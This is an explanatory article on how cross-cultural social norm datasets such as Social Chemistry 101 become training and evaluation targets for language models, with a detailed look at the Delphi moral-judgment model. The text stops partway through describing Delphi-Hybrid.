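# Cross-Cultural Social Norm Datasets as Behavioral Targets for Language Models

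## What a social norm is, and how a list of norms becomes a target for a model

A social norm is a shared expectation within a group about how to behave in a given kind of situation. People queue in order of arrival, lower their voices in a library and avoid running a blender at five in the morning, mostly without any written rule. Since 2020, researchers who work on language models (computer programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text) have been writing such expectations down. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) presented an early and much-reused collection of 292,000 short sentences, written by paid online workers, about the norms of English-speaking North America. Later collections draw on online text, etiquette guides and residents of particular countries.

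Researchers use these collections to test and train language models. In both cases, a norm statement (a sentence that reports a norm) becomes a target, meaning the answer or behavior that a test counts as correct or that training rewards. This step is easy to miss because the wording stays the same. The same statement can become several quite different targets, depending on what someone wants the model to do with it.

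### What makes something a norm

*Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014), gives a definition of social norms that recurs across this literature. A social norm exists where people prefer to follow a rule on condition that they hold two beliefs about the relevant group. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough people in the group follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough of them think one ought to follow it, and may punish those who don't. How many people are "enough" varies with the norm and with the person. For example, almost everyone returns favors, but a bride can skip the white dress without much trouble.

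The condition distinguishes social norms from habits, conventions and moral norms. Tooth brushing is a common habit rather than a norm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out, because people do it whatever they expect others to do. Putting the fork to the left of the plate is a convention, and the empirical expectation alone is enough to sustain it. People hold to moral norms regardless of what others do. That nobody else pays is a passable excuse for not paying one's dues, but killing prisoners is not excused because all the other soldiers did it. Bicchieri concedes that the line between social and moral norms may not be sharp, and the collections that followed often mix the two.

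In social psychology, *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) separates descriptive norms, what most people do, from injunctive norms, what most people approve or disapprove of. The two usually coincide, so the researchers studied littering, where they can differ. Most people disapprove of littering, but a filthy floor is good evidence that many do it anyway. The researchers left handbills on the windshields of 139 hospital visitors and watched from hiding. Society's disapproval of littering was the same in every condition, but 41% of drivers dropped the handbill on the ground in a parking garage that the researchers had strewn with trash, against 11% in a clean one. When an accomplice first dropped a handbill in front of the visitors to draw their attention to the floor, the figures were 54% and 6%; without that cue, they were 32% and 14%.

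Cialdini's terms describe the group itself, while Bicchieri's describe people's beliefs about the group, which can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Bicchieri describes how such errors can sustain a norm that most members of a group privately dislike. Each member sees the others complying and concludes that they approve, so nobody speaks up. In her account, what a person thinks others expect predicts behavior better than the person's own opinion of the norm.

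Anyone who collects norms therefore has to decide what to ask. The same respondent can give different answers to "What do people do?", "What do you approve of?" and "What do you think others approve of?" Economists have a procedure for the last question. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) used it in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, paying participants a £0.50 bonus when their rating of an action matched the most common rating among the other participants. The bonus gives participants a reason to report the group's view instead of their own. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) applies Bicchieri's distinction to simulated societies of language models. It privately queries each model in every round for both kinds of expectation, without treating the replies as human-like beliefs. Collections of norm statements seldom specify so carefully which question the annotators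 (the people who write or label the entries) are answering.

### Reporting a norm and endorsing it

The statement "People here think it is rude to leave food on the plate" can be true even if the person writing it down does not think so, because it reports what people in that place think. Bicchieri gives the much harsher example of honor killing, in which relatives murder a woman to restore the family's standing. It meets her definition of a social norm wherever families expect it of one another and shun those who refuse. A norm statement reporting that expectation would be accurate, but it would be terrible for a model to act on it.

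Researchers mark this distance between report and endorsement with the word "descriptive", which is confusing because Cialdini had already used it in a different sense. For Cialdini, a descriptive norm concerns what people do, and an injunctive norm concerns what they approve or disapprove of. In ethics, a descriptive claim reports what people believe to be right, and a prescriptive claim is about what is right. Forbes and colleagues define their basic unit, the rule of thumb, as a "descriptive cultural norm", and give the example "It's rude to run the blender at 5am." This sentence is descriptive in the ethical sense because it is meant to record what people think. In Cialdini's sense it is injunctive, because it concerns disapproval rather than how many people run blenders at that hour.

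"Normative" is ambiguous in the same way. Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, note that philosophers use it to mean prescriptive, while social scientists also use it for whatever most people do. Smoking indoors, for example, was once normative in this second sense across much of the world.

Jiang and colleagues trained a model called Delphi to judge everyday actions. They described the project as descriptive ethics, meaning that it reports "people think abandoning babies is bad" rather than "abandoning babies is bad". Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) rejected that description in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They argued that a moral judgment already prescribes how things ought to be, so a model that produces such judgments does prescriptive ethics whatever its training data were meant to record. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied by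 pointing to the World Values Survey, which has collected moral views from thousands of people since 1981 and reports the dominant ones by country or region without its staff thereby endorsing them.

The comparison with a survey works only if a norm is presented as the opinion of a particular group. Survey results name the country and are understood to be opinions, but a rule of thumb joins an action to a judgment without saying who holds it. Researchers can find the qualifier "English speakers in North America tend to think that" in the documentation, but a model trained on the sentence alone gets only "It's rude." In *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, a review of 127 publications on culture in language technology, Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024) observe that the field often overlooks the difference between descriptive and normative morality.

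### One norm statement, five uses

According to the same review, researchers commonly compare models with the world's cultures using the World Values Survey, the Pew Global Attitudes Survey and the psychologist Geert Hofstede's scales of national culture. These measure general attitudes, but a model has to act in particular situations. Knowing that a country's respondents place great weight on family or tradition doesn't settle whether a guest there may leave half a dumpling. In the littering experiment, between 6% and 54% of people littered depending on the state of the floor and where they were looking, even though the general attitude was the same. Liu and colleagues also note that models' answers to direct questions do not always match how they behave in conversation. Researchers therefore use norms tied to particular situations alongside the surveys.

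*Whose Norms* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) includes an item about a family dinner in Ukraine, adapted from an earlier etiquette collection called NormAd. The host watches as a guest finishes eating, and the norm statement is that the guest should finish the meal and compliment the host. If that statement is accurate, it can serve as a target in at least five ways.

| Use | What the model has to answer or do | What would count as correct |
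|---|---|---|
| Stating the norm | What do people in Ukraine expect of a dinner guest at the end of the meal? | Finish the food and compliment the host |
| Predicting acceptability | A guest leaves a third of the food and says nothing about it. Would people in Ukraine find this acceptable? | No |
| Advising a user | I'm at dinner with a family in Ukraine and I'm full. Should I leave the rest? | Open to dispute |
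| Governing the model's own conduct | Write to the host on the guest's behalf | A message that praises the meal |
| Giving a moral verdict | Is it wrong to leave food on your plate? | "Yes, it's rude" |

Stating a Ukrainian norm is the least demanding task for a model. The answer is correct if enough Ukrainians hold the expectation, and the model can give it without judging whether the custom is good.

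An acceptability judgment is a verdict on whether people in a given place would find an action acceptable. It is still a report of their views, but the model now has to apply the norm to a case, so details matter. For example, a guest who leaves food because of an allergy has not obviously offended anyone, and the norm statement doesn't help the model work that out. Residents may also disagree about the case even when they all recognize the norm.

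Advice brings in somebody with interests. In one version of the item the guest is an older visitor from the United Kingdom who would prefer to leave some food on the plate to signal satisfaction, and Borah and colleagues treat neither choice as the single correct answer. A formula that economists use for cooperation shows what a norm statement leaves out. In the simplified version that Niszczota and Antoniou give, a person who cooperates less than the norm requires gets

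u = x − γ(c − c*)²

where x is the material payoff, c is how much the person cooperates, c* is the level that the norm sets, and γ is how strongly this person wants to follow norms. Anyone at or above c* simply gets x. Dinner isn't a cooperation game, but the division of labor carries over. A norm statement supplies c*. Good advice also needs something like x and γ, which differ from guest to guest and which only the guest can supply.

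The word "should" is also ambiguous. Talat and colleagues point out that "should I do my homework?" can be a question about the asker's desires, their goals or the rules, and only the last could count as an ethical question. A guest who asks whether they should finish the food on their plate most likely wants the evening to go well. "Yes, if you'd like to please your host" answers their question, but "Yes, leaving food is wrong" treats it as an ethical one.

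This example only partly fits a model's own conduct. Half of the norm doesn't apply, because a language model doesn't eat. The other half applies once the model writes to the host for the guest, or talks to the host directly, and then someone has to decide whether a norm for guests also binds a guest's software. There is some evidence that people don't simply carry their norms over to machines. Niszczota and Antoniou ran two experiments with 2,658 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. In one of them, British participants rated the appropriateness of 11 ways of splitting £10 with another person. Some were told that a human had chosen the split, others that the human had delegated the choice to a language model. Participants rated the model's offers less appropriate overall, although the most common response did not change. In a second game, where the other party could refuse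 the offer, participants found it more appropriate to refuse a machine's offer than a human's, but they were no less accepting of a machine that did the refusing. These are small games about money, and results for table manners might differ. Still, a collection of norms about human guests can't be assumed to work as a code of conduct for a model.

When the norm is stated as a moral verdict, the sentence no longer mentions Ukraine. "It's rude to leave food on your plate" then applies to a diner in Lagos or Lima, and to people who have never heard of the custom. Talat and colleagues objected to this use, and their objection seems right here because the sentence no longer reports a local expectation. Researchers disagree about which other uses local expectations can justify.

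### How the target reaches the model

Before training or testing, researchers usually reduce several annotators' answers to one. They commonly use a majority label, which treats the most common response as the correct answer. For example, Delphi's data included model-written judgments that three workers checked, and the simple majority decided. A two-to-one vote therefore produced the same label as a unanimous one. The alternative is to keep the response distribution, which is the share of people who gave each answer.

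Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. Jiang and colleagues made Delphi by fine-tuning a general-purpose text model with 11 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The wording of the examples determines which use of a norm the model learns. Pairing the Ukrainian norm with "What do people there expect?" trains the model to report the norm, while pairing it with "Is this wrong?" trains the model to give a verdict.

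A reward model scores another model's answers so that trainers can adjust that model toward answers with higher scores. This lets them train on far more answers than people could read, but any confusion between reporting a norm and obeying it affects the scores.

An LLM (large language model) judge is a model that researchers use to grade other models' answers. Researchers can also use a judge to check the test itself, as Borah and colleagues did when they ran one over their whole dataset and removed the items it flagged. The judge's instructions matter as much as the norm statement does. Suppose a model tells the guest in Ukraine that the family will expect a clean plate, but that it's fine to stop eating when full. A judge told to check whether the answer states the norm correctly should pass it, but one told to check whether the answer upholds the norm may well fail it.

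## Social Chemistry 101: rules of thumb written by crowd workers

People rarely put their social norms into words, so Forbes and colleagues collected about 104,000 one-line situations and asked crowd workers which norms each one brought to mind. On Reddit, the forum r/confessions supplied 32,000 post titles, and r/amitheasshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, supplied 30,000. Another 30,000 situations are sentences from ROCStories, a corpus of five-sentence stories about everyday life. The remaining 12,000 are headlines from the American advice column Dear Abby, such as "Pushy Party Guests Make Themselves Too Much at Home." Workers saw only the line itself, not the full post or the verdict Reddit users had reached.

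About 60% of the situations therefore come from people confessing something or arguing about it. Norms that everyone follows without conflict probably appear less often in this material than norms about ex-partners and money.

For each situation, a worker wrote one to five rules of thumb, as if teaching a five-year-old the basics of acceptable conduct. Each rule had to make sense to someone who hadn't seen the situation, and to apply more widely without becoming vague. In the instructions' example, the situation is "Not tipping my cashier last Tuesday." "Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday is rude" is too specific, "It's rude to be cheap" is too vague, and "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores" is about right. Workers were told not to submit both a rule and its reversal, because Forbes and colleagues considered most reversals trivial. They collected 292,000 rules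 averaging ten words, about 260,000 of them unique.

Next, a worker, usually not the one who wrote the rule, separated the action from the judgment and labeled both. The labels cover 12 attributes, including whom the rule addresses and whether that person performs the action in the situation. The dataset has 365,000 of these annotations, more than it has rules, because some rules went to several workers. Forbes and colleagues sent 400 rules to 50 workers each. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* that most of the other rules have a single annotation.

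### What the labels measure

Four of the attributes matter most to anyone who wants to use the rules as targets.

| Attribute | Question to the worker | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Social judgment | Which option best matches the rule's original judgment of the action? | Very bad (−2), bad (−1), expected/OK (0), good (1), very good (2) |
| Anticipated agreement | What portion of people probably agree? | Almost no one (0), 5–25% (1), about half (2), 75–90% (3), over 90% (4) |
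| Cultural pressure | How much cultural pressure do you, or those you know, feel about the action? | From strong pressure against (−2) to strong pressure for (2) |
| Legality | Where you live, how legal is the action? | Illegal, tolerated or dependent on circumstances, legal |

Forbes and colleagues instructed workers to label social judgment by transcribing the judgment already in the rule, rather than giving their own opinion. If the rule is "It's rude to boo your own team," a worker who approves of booing should still choose "bad." They did this so that the dataset could represent controversial opinions faithfully and mark them as controversial.

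The marking relies on anticipated agreement, which is one worker's guess about what other people believe, and nobody polled those people. The question doesn't name a group either, so a worker in rural Ohio may have pictured the neighbors, the whole country or everyone on Earth. Unlike Niszczota and Antoniou's participants, workers earned no bonus for guessing correctly. Forbes and colleagues write that workers can also use the label to register their own disagreement with a rule, so a low number could mean that few people believe the rule or that the worker doesn't.

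Galarnyk and colleagues measured how well the workers' guesses match on the 400 rules with 50 annotations each. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and got −0.032. This value may overstate the disagreement, because alpha is also low when workers give nearly every rule the same one or two answers. Even so, it is a good reason not to read a single worker's "75–90%" as an estimate of public opinion.

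Forbes and colleagues equate the legality label with prescriptive norms, or what one ought to do, and the cultural pressure label with descriptive norms, or what one is socially influenced to do. This differs from Cialdini's usage, in which pressure from family and friends is injunctive. None of the four labels is descriptive in his sense, because none records how many people perform the action. Legality is also a poor stand-in for what one ought to do, since the instructions give coughing without covering one's mouth as an example of a legal action. For comparisons with work in psychology, the questions in the table are a better guide than the theoretical names.

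### Four rules about one punch

Forbes and colleagues illustrate their approach with the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me" and four rules:

1. It is unacceptable to injure a person.
2. People should not steal from others.
3. It is bad to betray a friend.
4. It is OK to want to take revenge.

The narrator did wrong under rule 1, and the friend did wrong under rules 2 and 3. Rule 4 partly supports the narrator, but it covers only wanting revenge, not the punch. All four can be accurate reports of what people think, and any of them is a correct answer if a model is asked for a norm relevant to the situation. But none of them settles whether the punch was wrong, because the dataset doesn't rank the rules or give an overall verdict.

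The conflict is sharper when two rules address the same person. In slides about the project, Forbes and colleagues use the situation "asking my boyfriend to stop being friends with his ex." One rule, labeled "bad," is that it's not right to tell another person who to spend time with. Another, labeled "expected/OK," is that it's okay to ask your partner to stop doing something that makes you uncomfortable. Much of the difference lies in the verbs "tell" and "ask," and whoever picks a rule has already decided which one describes what the narrator did.

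To plot the rules on a graph, Forbes and colleagues multiply two of the labels:

score = social judgment × anticipated agreement

The scale runs from −8, for actions that supposedly everyone agrees are very bad, to +8, for actions that supposedly everyone agrees are very good. Suppose a worker labels injuring a person "very bad" (−2) and guesses that over 90% of people agree (4). The score is −2 × 4 = −8. If the worker labels wanting revenge "expected/OK" (0), the score is 0 regardless of how many people the worker thinks agree.

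The product loses information. A score of −4 can mean a bad action on which nearly everyone agrees (−1 × 4) or a very bad one on which people are split (−2 × 2), and a norm collection should distinguish these cases. A zero can mean a neutral action or a harsh judgment that almost no one shares. Forbes and colleagues concede in a footnote that multiplying ranked categories is an abuse of notation, and they offer the plots only as illustrations. The plots are still useful for showing that workers judge some actions good or bad but feel no pressure about them, and judge others morally neutral but under strong pressure.

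### Does the dataset treat the majority as right?

*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 culture benchmarks and lists Social Chemistry 101 among those that use majority votes as ground truth. The paper adds that the dataset trains models on the most common answers and so treats disagreement as noise.

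The data don't support this. The file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, has one row for each worker's annotation of each rule and identifies workers by anonymous numbers. No column contains a majority label. One of the 400 heavily annotated rules is "Making dinner is economical as opposed to eating out." In a sample of 22 of its rows, 12 workers judged the action "expected/OK," eight chose "good" and one chose "bad." The last worker classed the action as something that happens to a person and gave no judgment. The scores for this harmless rule range from −1 × 1 = −1 to 1 × 4 = 4.

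Because the dataset keeps every answer, it also keeps mistakes. The worker who answered −1 split the sentence in the wrong place, entering "Making dinner is economical" as the action and "as opposed to eating out" as the judgment. The same worker guessed that 75–90% of people agree with the rule, so the −1 looks like a mistake rather than evidence that a minority disapproves of home cooking. A response distribution from this dataset therefore mixes real differences of opinion with confusion about the form.

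*Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023) includes an example in which five workers guessed how many people would agree that it's okay to have an abortion. Three chose "controversial," one chose "common belief" and one chose the option for beliefs that people hold occasionally. A majority vote would have produced the label "controversial," which preserves the fact that people disagree but not who disagrees or why.

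Most of the 292,000 rules cannot have a majority label, because one worker wrote the rule and only one labeled it. This seems a more serious weakness than the one AlKhamissi and colleagues allege, because a rule can enter the dataset as a norm of North American life on the judgment of two people. Their criticism applies better to some later uses of the dataset. Galarnyk and colleagues, for instance, take the most common of the 50 guesses as the human answer and acknowledge that this overlooks variation among annotators. Elsewhere in their paper, AlKhamissi and colleagues credit Social Chemistry 101 with keeping graded judgments instead of reducing them to a single answer.

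### Whose norms these are

Forbes and colleagues limit their claims to "English-speaking cultures represented within North America." They expect punching someone to be about as unacceptable in many other places, but they expect the acceptability of kissing someone on the cheek as a greeting to vary. The scope is narrower in practice because all the annotators lived in the United States.

The 137 workers who passed the qualification test and took part were 55% women, 89% white and 7% Black by self-identification, and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. The largest age group, at 39%, was 30 to 39. Forbes and colleagues used the 400 heavily annotated rules to check whether background affected the labels. Women, city dwellers, people in larger households and residents of Democratic-leaning states guessed that somewhat more people would agree with the judgments of actions. These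 effects were small, and the largest coefficient was 0.104, for gender. Only the politics of the worker's state had a detectable effect on the cultural pressure labels, with a coefficient of 0.023. The analysis provides little evidence about race because so few of the workers were not white. It also uses the politics of a worker's state as a crude proxy for the worker's own.

Asking people elsewhere is a better test of scope. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) had 612 volunteers from around the world judge 300 actions from the dataset, then correlated each group's average answers with the original labels. The correlation was 0.76 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, 0.54 for a group of African and Islamic countries and 0.45 for Latin America. It was also 0.76 for native English speakers, compared with 0.62 for everyone else.

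These figures support the stated limit, but they don't show a simple split between the West and the rest of the world. East Asian countries that the study groups as Confucian reached 0.75, compared with 0.65 for Protestant Europe. Some of the low correlations may also reflect small samples, because averages of fewer answers are noisier and noise lowers the correlation. Latin America contributed 281 judgments, while English-speaking countries contributed 8,289. Santy and colleagues also chose items partly because they were open to dispute, so agreement on the whole dataset could well be higher.

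### The Neural Norm Transformer

Forbes and colleagues trained several language models of the time on the rules and called the result the Neural Norm Transformer. Its scores are of historical interest now, but the design shows what they hoped to get out of the data. Given a situation s, they wanted a model to produce a rule r, an action a and the labels for both, b_r and b_a. The joint probability splits into two factors:

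p(r, a, b_r, b_a | s) = p(a, b_a | r, b_r, s) × p(r, b_r | s)

The second factor, writing and labeling a rule for a new situation, is the interesting one. The first, predicting the action given the rule, is too easy because a rule nearly contains its action. For example, "It's rude to run the blender at 5am" includes almost the exact words of the action "running the blender at 5am." The researchers therefore had a separate model predict the action from the situation alone, p(a, b_a | s).

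Each model learned five tasks at once. For rules, the tasks were to take a situation s and write a rule r, p(r | s); predict the rule's labels b_r, p(b_r | s); write a rule that fits given labels, p(r | s, b_r); label a given rule, p(b_r | s, r); or choose labels and write a rule to match, p(r, b_r | s). The researchers joined the parts of each example into one string and trained the models to predict it token by token, as is standard for language models. They tested the models on situations the models had not seen.

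Human raters scored output both when a model chose its own labels and when it had to follow labels that workers had assigned. They scored relevance to the situation from 1 to 3, and the fit between text and labels in micro-F1, which for labels with a single answer is the share that match. GPT-2 XL, the largest model, had micro-F1 scores from 0.28 to 0.91 across the attributes. It scored highest on agency, meaning whether the action is something a person does or something that happens to them, and lowest on whether the character in the situation is doing the action.

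The high scores on agency and legality are less impressive than they look, because most actions in the dataset are legal things that people do, which leaves little to get wrong. As a baseline, Forbes and colleagues drew rules at random from the training data, along with the labels that workers had given them. These scored 0.90 on agency and 0.80 on legality, against 0.91 and 0.82 for GPT-2 XL when it chose its own labels. On social judgment, the random rules beat the model by 0.57 to 0.51. Since people had written and labeled those rules, the 0.57 also suggests that raters and workers did not often read a judgment the same way.

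GPT-2 XL did outperform random rules in two respects. It scored above 2.5 on relevance to the situation, while random rules scored about 1.2. When the labels were fixed in advance, it also scored 0.51 on social judgment, against 0.27 for random rules. One example in the slides is the situation "tattooing my boyfriend while he was sleeping." A worker wrote that you should never put a permanent mark on someone without their consent. The model's rule, which the presenter graded C+, was that it's wrong to do something that could hurt your significant other. That is true enough but misses the point about consent.

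Forbes and colleagues then had the model write and label rules for 50,000 political headlines from 2018, and compared the labels with ratings of each outlet's politics and reliability. The model wrote more rules about fairness and care for headlines from left-leaning outlets, and more about loyalty and sanctity for those from right-leaning outlets. This matches moral foundations theory, a psychological account of how liberals and conservatives differ in their moral concerns. The rules for headlines from more reliable outlets contained more advice and less moralizing. Forbes and colleagues describe the match with earlier findings as strong, but the largest correlation in either comparison is 0.069, which corresponds to less than half a percent of the variation. With 50,000 headlines, even a tiny effect is statistically significant. The patterns also describe rules that a model wrote, not what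 readers thought of the headlines.

### What later work took from it

The rules stayed in use longer than the model. Jiang and colleagues used them in training Delphi, and others have taken whichever parts they needed, often leaving out the labels that qualify a rule.

*TrustGPT* (2023), a test of how trustworthy language models are, keeps only the action and the wording of the judgment, and drops the guess about agreement. It sorts the judgments into good, okay and bad, and puts "expected" under good. In the original labels, "expected" and "OK" share the neutral middle of the scale, so *TrustGPT* can count a merely normal action as good.

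Another project, *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022), used the rules to explain why particular Reddit users judge posts as they do. For most situations, the available rules supported only one side, so the researchers created opposing rules by swapping judgment words for their opposites. The original workers were not supposed to submit mirror-image rules of this kind. The added rules are useful as candidate reasons, but they aren't reports of a norm, because no worker wrote them down as something people believe.

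Two later studies used the workers' individual answers. Wan and colleagues obtained the workers' demographic details from Forbes and trained a model to predict how much annotators would disagree about a rule. Adding one annotator's details at a time cut the mean squared error from 0.056 to 0.009, though they say part of the gain may come from repeating each rule once per annotator. Galarnyk and colleagues asked 11 language models the agreement question and found that their guesses were closest to those of younger and better-off workers. Only 11 of the 100 workers in that comparison were 50 or older, so the age result depends on few older workers.

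Researchers have not always kept the stated scope of the rules when reusing them. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drew 156 of the 975 "universal" norms in *ScopeBench* from Social Chemistry 101.

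## Delphi: a model trained to judge actions by crowd opinion

Delphi was the largest reuse of Social Chemistry 101 and is the clearest case of norm statements becoming a target for moral verdicts. The model judged "helping a friend" as "it's good" and "helping a friend spread fake news" as "it's bad." Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi in October 2021 with a preprint and a public website. They rewrote the preprint in 2022 as *Can Machines Learn Morality*, partly to answer critics. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presented the project in a journal, with newer baselines and a system that adds explicit moral rules.

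### The Commonsense Norm Bank

Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, has 1.67 million examples. Jiang and colleagues assembled it from five existing collections: Social Chemistry 101, Moral Stories, Scruples, Social Bias Frames and ETHICS.

| Collection | What it contains | What Delphi learned from it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | Rules of thumb about everyday situations | The judgment in the rule, and whether to accept or reject the rule | 1,449,134 |
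| Moral Stories | Stories in which one action follows a norm and another breaks it | Following the norm is good, breaking it is bad | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Pairs of actions, with workers' choice of the less ethical one | Which of two actions is more acceptable | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Frames | Social media posts labeled for offensiveness and lewdness | Posting something offensive or lewd is bad | 28,242 |
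| ETHICS | Short scenarios about clear-cut everyday conduct | The action is good or bad | 20,948 |

About 87% of Delphi's training examples come directly from Social Chemistry 101. Moral Stories also builds on norms from that dataset, which brings the share derived from it to 95%. The narrow pool of American workers behind Social Chemistry 101 therefore influenced nearly everything Delphi learned.

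The size of the Norm Bank also overstates how many judgments people made. The researchers reworded each action as a statement and as a question, with and without its situation, and gave every version the same answer. Each action from Moral Stories appears in six wordings, so that dataset's 144,000 examples cover only about 24,000 actions.

To merge the labels, the researchers gave most examples an answer made up of a class and a short phrase such as "it's rude." The class is positive, negative or "discretionary," meaning that the choice is up to the individual. In Social Chemistry 101, the phrase comes from the worker's own rule. The other collections had no such phrases, so the researchers drew them from a list they had written.

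This format omits most of what Social Chemistry 101 recorded about disagreement. It reduces the five grades of social judgment to three classes. *Can Machines Learn Morality* does not list cultural pressure or the annotator's guess about how many people would agree among the fields used as training data. As a result, a rule that its annotator thought almost nobody would accept trained Delphi in the same way as one that nearly everybody accepts.

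The researchers made the 477,514 yes/no examples by taking rules of thumb and reversing their judgments with a largely automatic procedure. They then trained Delphi to accept the originals and reject the reversals. For example, "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" got the answer "Yes, it's ok," and "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend" got "No, it's ok." This is harmless for trips, but for a contested norm it trains the model to call a view false because one worker held the opposite view. The official task was to predict whether "general society" agrees with a statement, and one worker's rule can't establish that.

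The smaller collections contained little disagreement to begin with. ETHICS excludes divisive cases such as mercy killing and capital punishment by design. In Moral Stories, workers were told to write immoral actions, so the label "bad" comes from their instructions rather than from a vote.

The Norm Bank's training labels came from its source collections. It did not average opinions on each question, and in most cases it had only one opinion. In their 2021 critique, Talat and colleagues mistakenly described the labels as majority votes among three workers. Those votes were part of the evaluation, in which workers checked a sample of Delphi's answers.

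Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned Unicorn, a model that already had training on commonsense questions. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, assume that the training minimized the usual loss,

L = −Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

where sₙ is the description of a situation and jₙ is the recorded judgment. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the recorded judgment. With many people's answers to each situation, a model that did this perfectly would reproduce the response distribution. With one answer per situation it can only borrow from similar cases, and a single printed verdict hides whatever it has learned about the split.

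### What 92.8% accuracy means

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi's answers to unseen Norm Bank examples match workers' judgments 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. *Can Machines Learn Morality* gives the detailed scores behind these figures.

| Measure (%) | Delphi | GPT-3 with 30 examples | GPT-3 with none | Always giving the commonest label |
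|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an action, three classes | 80.4 | 49.9 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| Verdict on an action, bad or not bad | 93.5 | 68.9 | 52.3 | 66.1 |
| Accepting or rejecting a statement | 98.0 | 82.2 | 68.1 | 50.0 |
| Workers find the verdict plausible | 91.2 | 83.9 | – | – |
| Workers find the yes/no answer plausible | 94.3 | 81.6 | – | – |

The 92.8% is the average of the last two rows, the share of answers that at least two of three workers found plausible. That is easier to achieve than matching the original label. GPT-3's 60.2% is the average of its scores in the second and third rows, so the two headline figures measure different things. Delphi averages about 96% on those same two rows, so a like-for-like comparison favors it even more.

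On the original three classes, Delphi matched the label only 80.4% of the time. The researchers merged "positive" and "discretionary" because the two are hard to separate; eating an apple, for instance, could be either. Merging them is reasonable for catching bad actions, but it loses the distinction between what people approve of and what they merely tolerate. The 98% on yes/no statements is less impressive than it looks because half of those statements are reversals, which Forbes and colleagues had considered mostly trivial.

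The journal version adds GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples. The researchers conclude that general training does not enable models to fully predict human moral judgment. But Delphi, unlike these models, was trained on more than a million examples in exactly the test's format. GPT-3's average on the second and third rows rose from 60% to about 76% with 30 examples, so some of the gap probably comes from unfamiliarity with the kind of answer the test requires. The comparison also includes no model newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

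Another result suggests that much of the Norm Bank is easy. Training on 0.1% of the data, or about 1,400 examples, gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for the full set.

The more interesting test used 259 situations in which the researchers added or changed details. Delphi returned "it's rude" for ignoring a friend's phone call, but "it's ok" when the two had just had a fight. It disapproved of mowing the lawn late at night, except in the middle of nowhere. It got 88.7% of these cases right. The researchers report a 16.1-point lead over GPT-3 with 30 examples, but GPT-3 did better with three examples, which reduced Delphi's lead to 13.3 points.

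### The public demo

Visitors to the website could enter any action, and by the 2022 revision they had submitted more than four million queries. *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *The Verge* all covered the demo. Some of the attention went to absurd verdicts. According to a TechRadar headline, the chatbot had justified sacrificing colonists to create a biological weapon if doing so created jobs.

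The researchers found the same weakness themselves. Delphi returned "wrong" for committing genocide but "okay" for committing genocide "if it creates jobs," apparently because job creation usually accompanies good actions. It returned "cruel" for torturing a cat in secret but "okay" for torturing a cat if others don't see it. It rated practicing the drums "okay" at 12:00 and 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30. Delphi also took some idioms literally and returned "rude" for telling someone to "break a leg."

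Delphi's knowledge of other cultures was patchy. It returned "normal" for greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek in France and "rude" for doing so in Vietnam, and the researchers count both answers as correct. But it returned "normal" for eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka, where people consider this unclean. The Norm Bank contains almost no examples from which Delphi could have learned this.

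By the end of 2021, the site carried a notice telling people not to use the outputs as advice for humans. The researchers later removed the mode that compared two actions.

### Adding principles to the crowd's verdicts

To measure social bias, the researchers combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people. This gave 8,094 sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property." They counted every wrong answer as bias. Delphi failed on 1.3% of the sentences overall and 6.1% of those about socioeconomic groups, including the poor, the homeless and, to a lesser degree, the rich. It made no errors for gender or sexual orientation. When the sentences said that people "should have" a right, the error rate fell to 0.2%.

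The effect of "should" makes the first figure hard to interpret. "Poor people have the right to own property" can be a moral claim or a claim about the law in some country, and the legal claim may be false. The test also compares Delphi's answers with a moral standard rather than with its annotators' beliefs. *Can Machines Learn Morality* acknowledges this and calls the test a prescriptive constraint. Statements of rights also don't cover the kind of query that Delphi publicly got wrong, such as "black people walking towards you at night."

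For a second model, Delphi+, the researchers selected 78,131 queries from the demo, many of them about race, gender or other identities. At least three workers checked Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if necessary. The researchers kept conflicting answers, so the new data includes some of the disagreement that the Norm Bank lacks. The error rate on the human rights test fell to 0.7% with the original wording and 0.1% with "should," and performance on the Norm Bank stayed about the same.

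The journal version adds Delphi-Hybrid, which combines crowd judgments with ten moral rules adapted from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain." It works in four steps:

1. Software paraphrases the query and splits it into parts. "Mass genocide for greater good" yields, among others, "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good."
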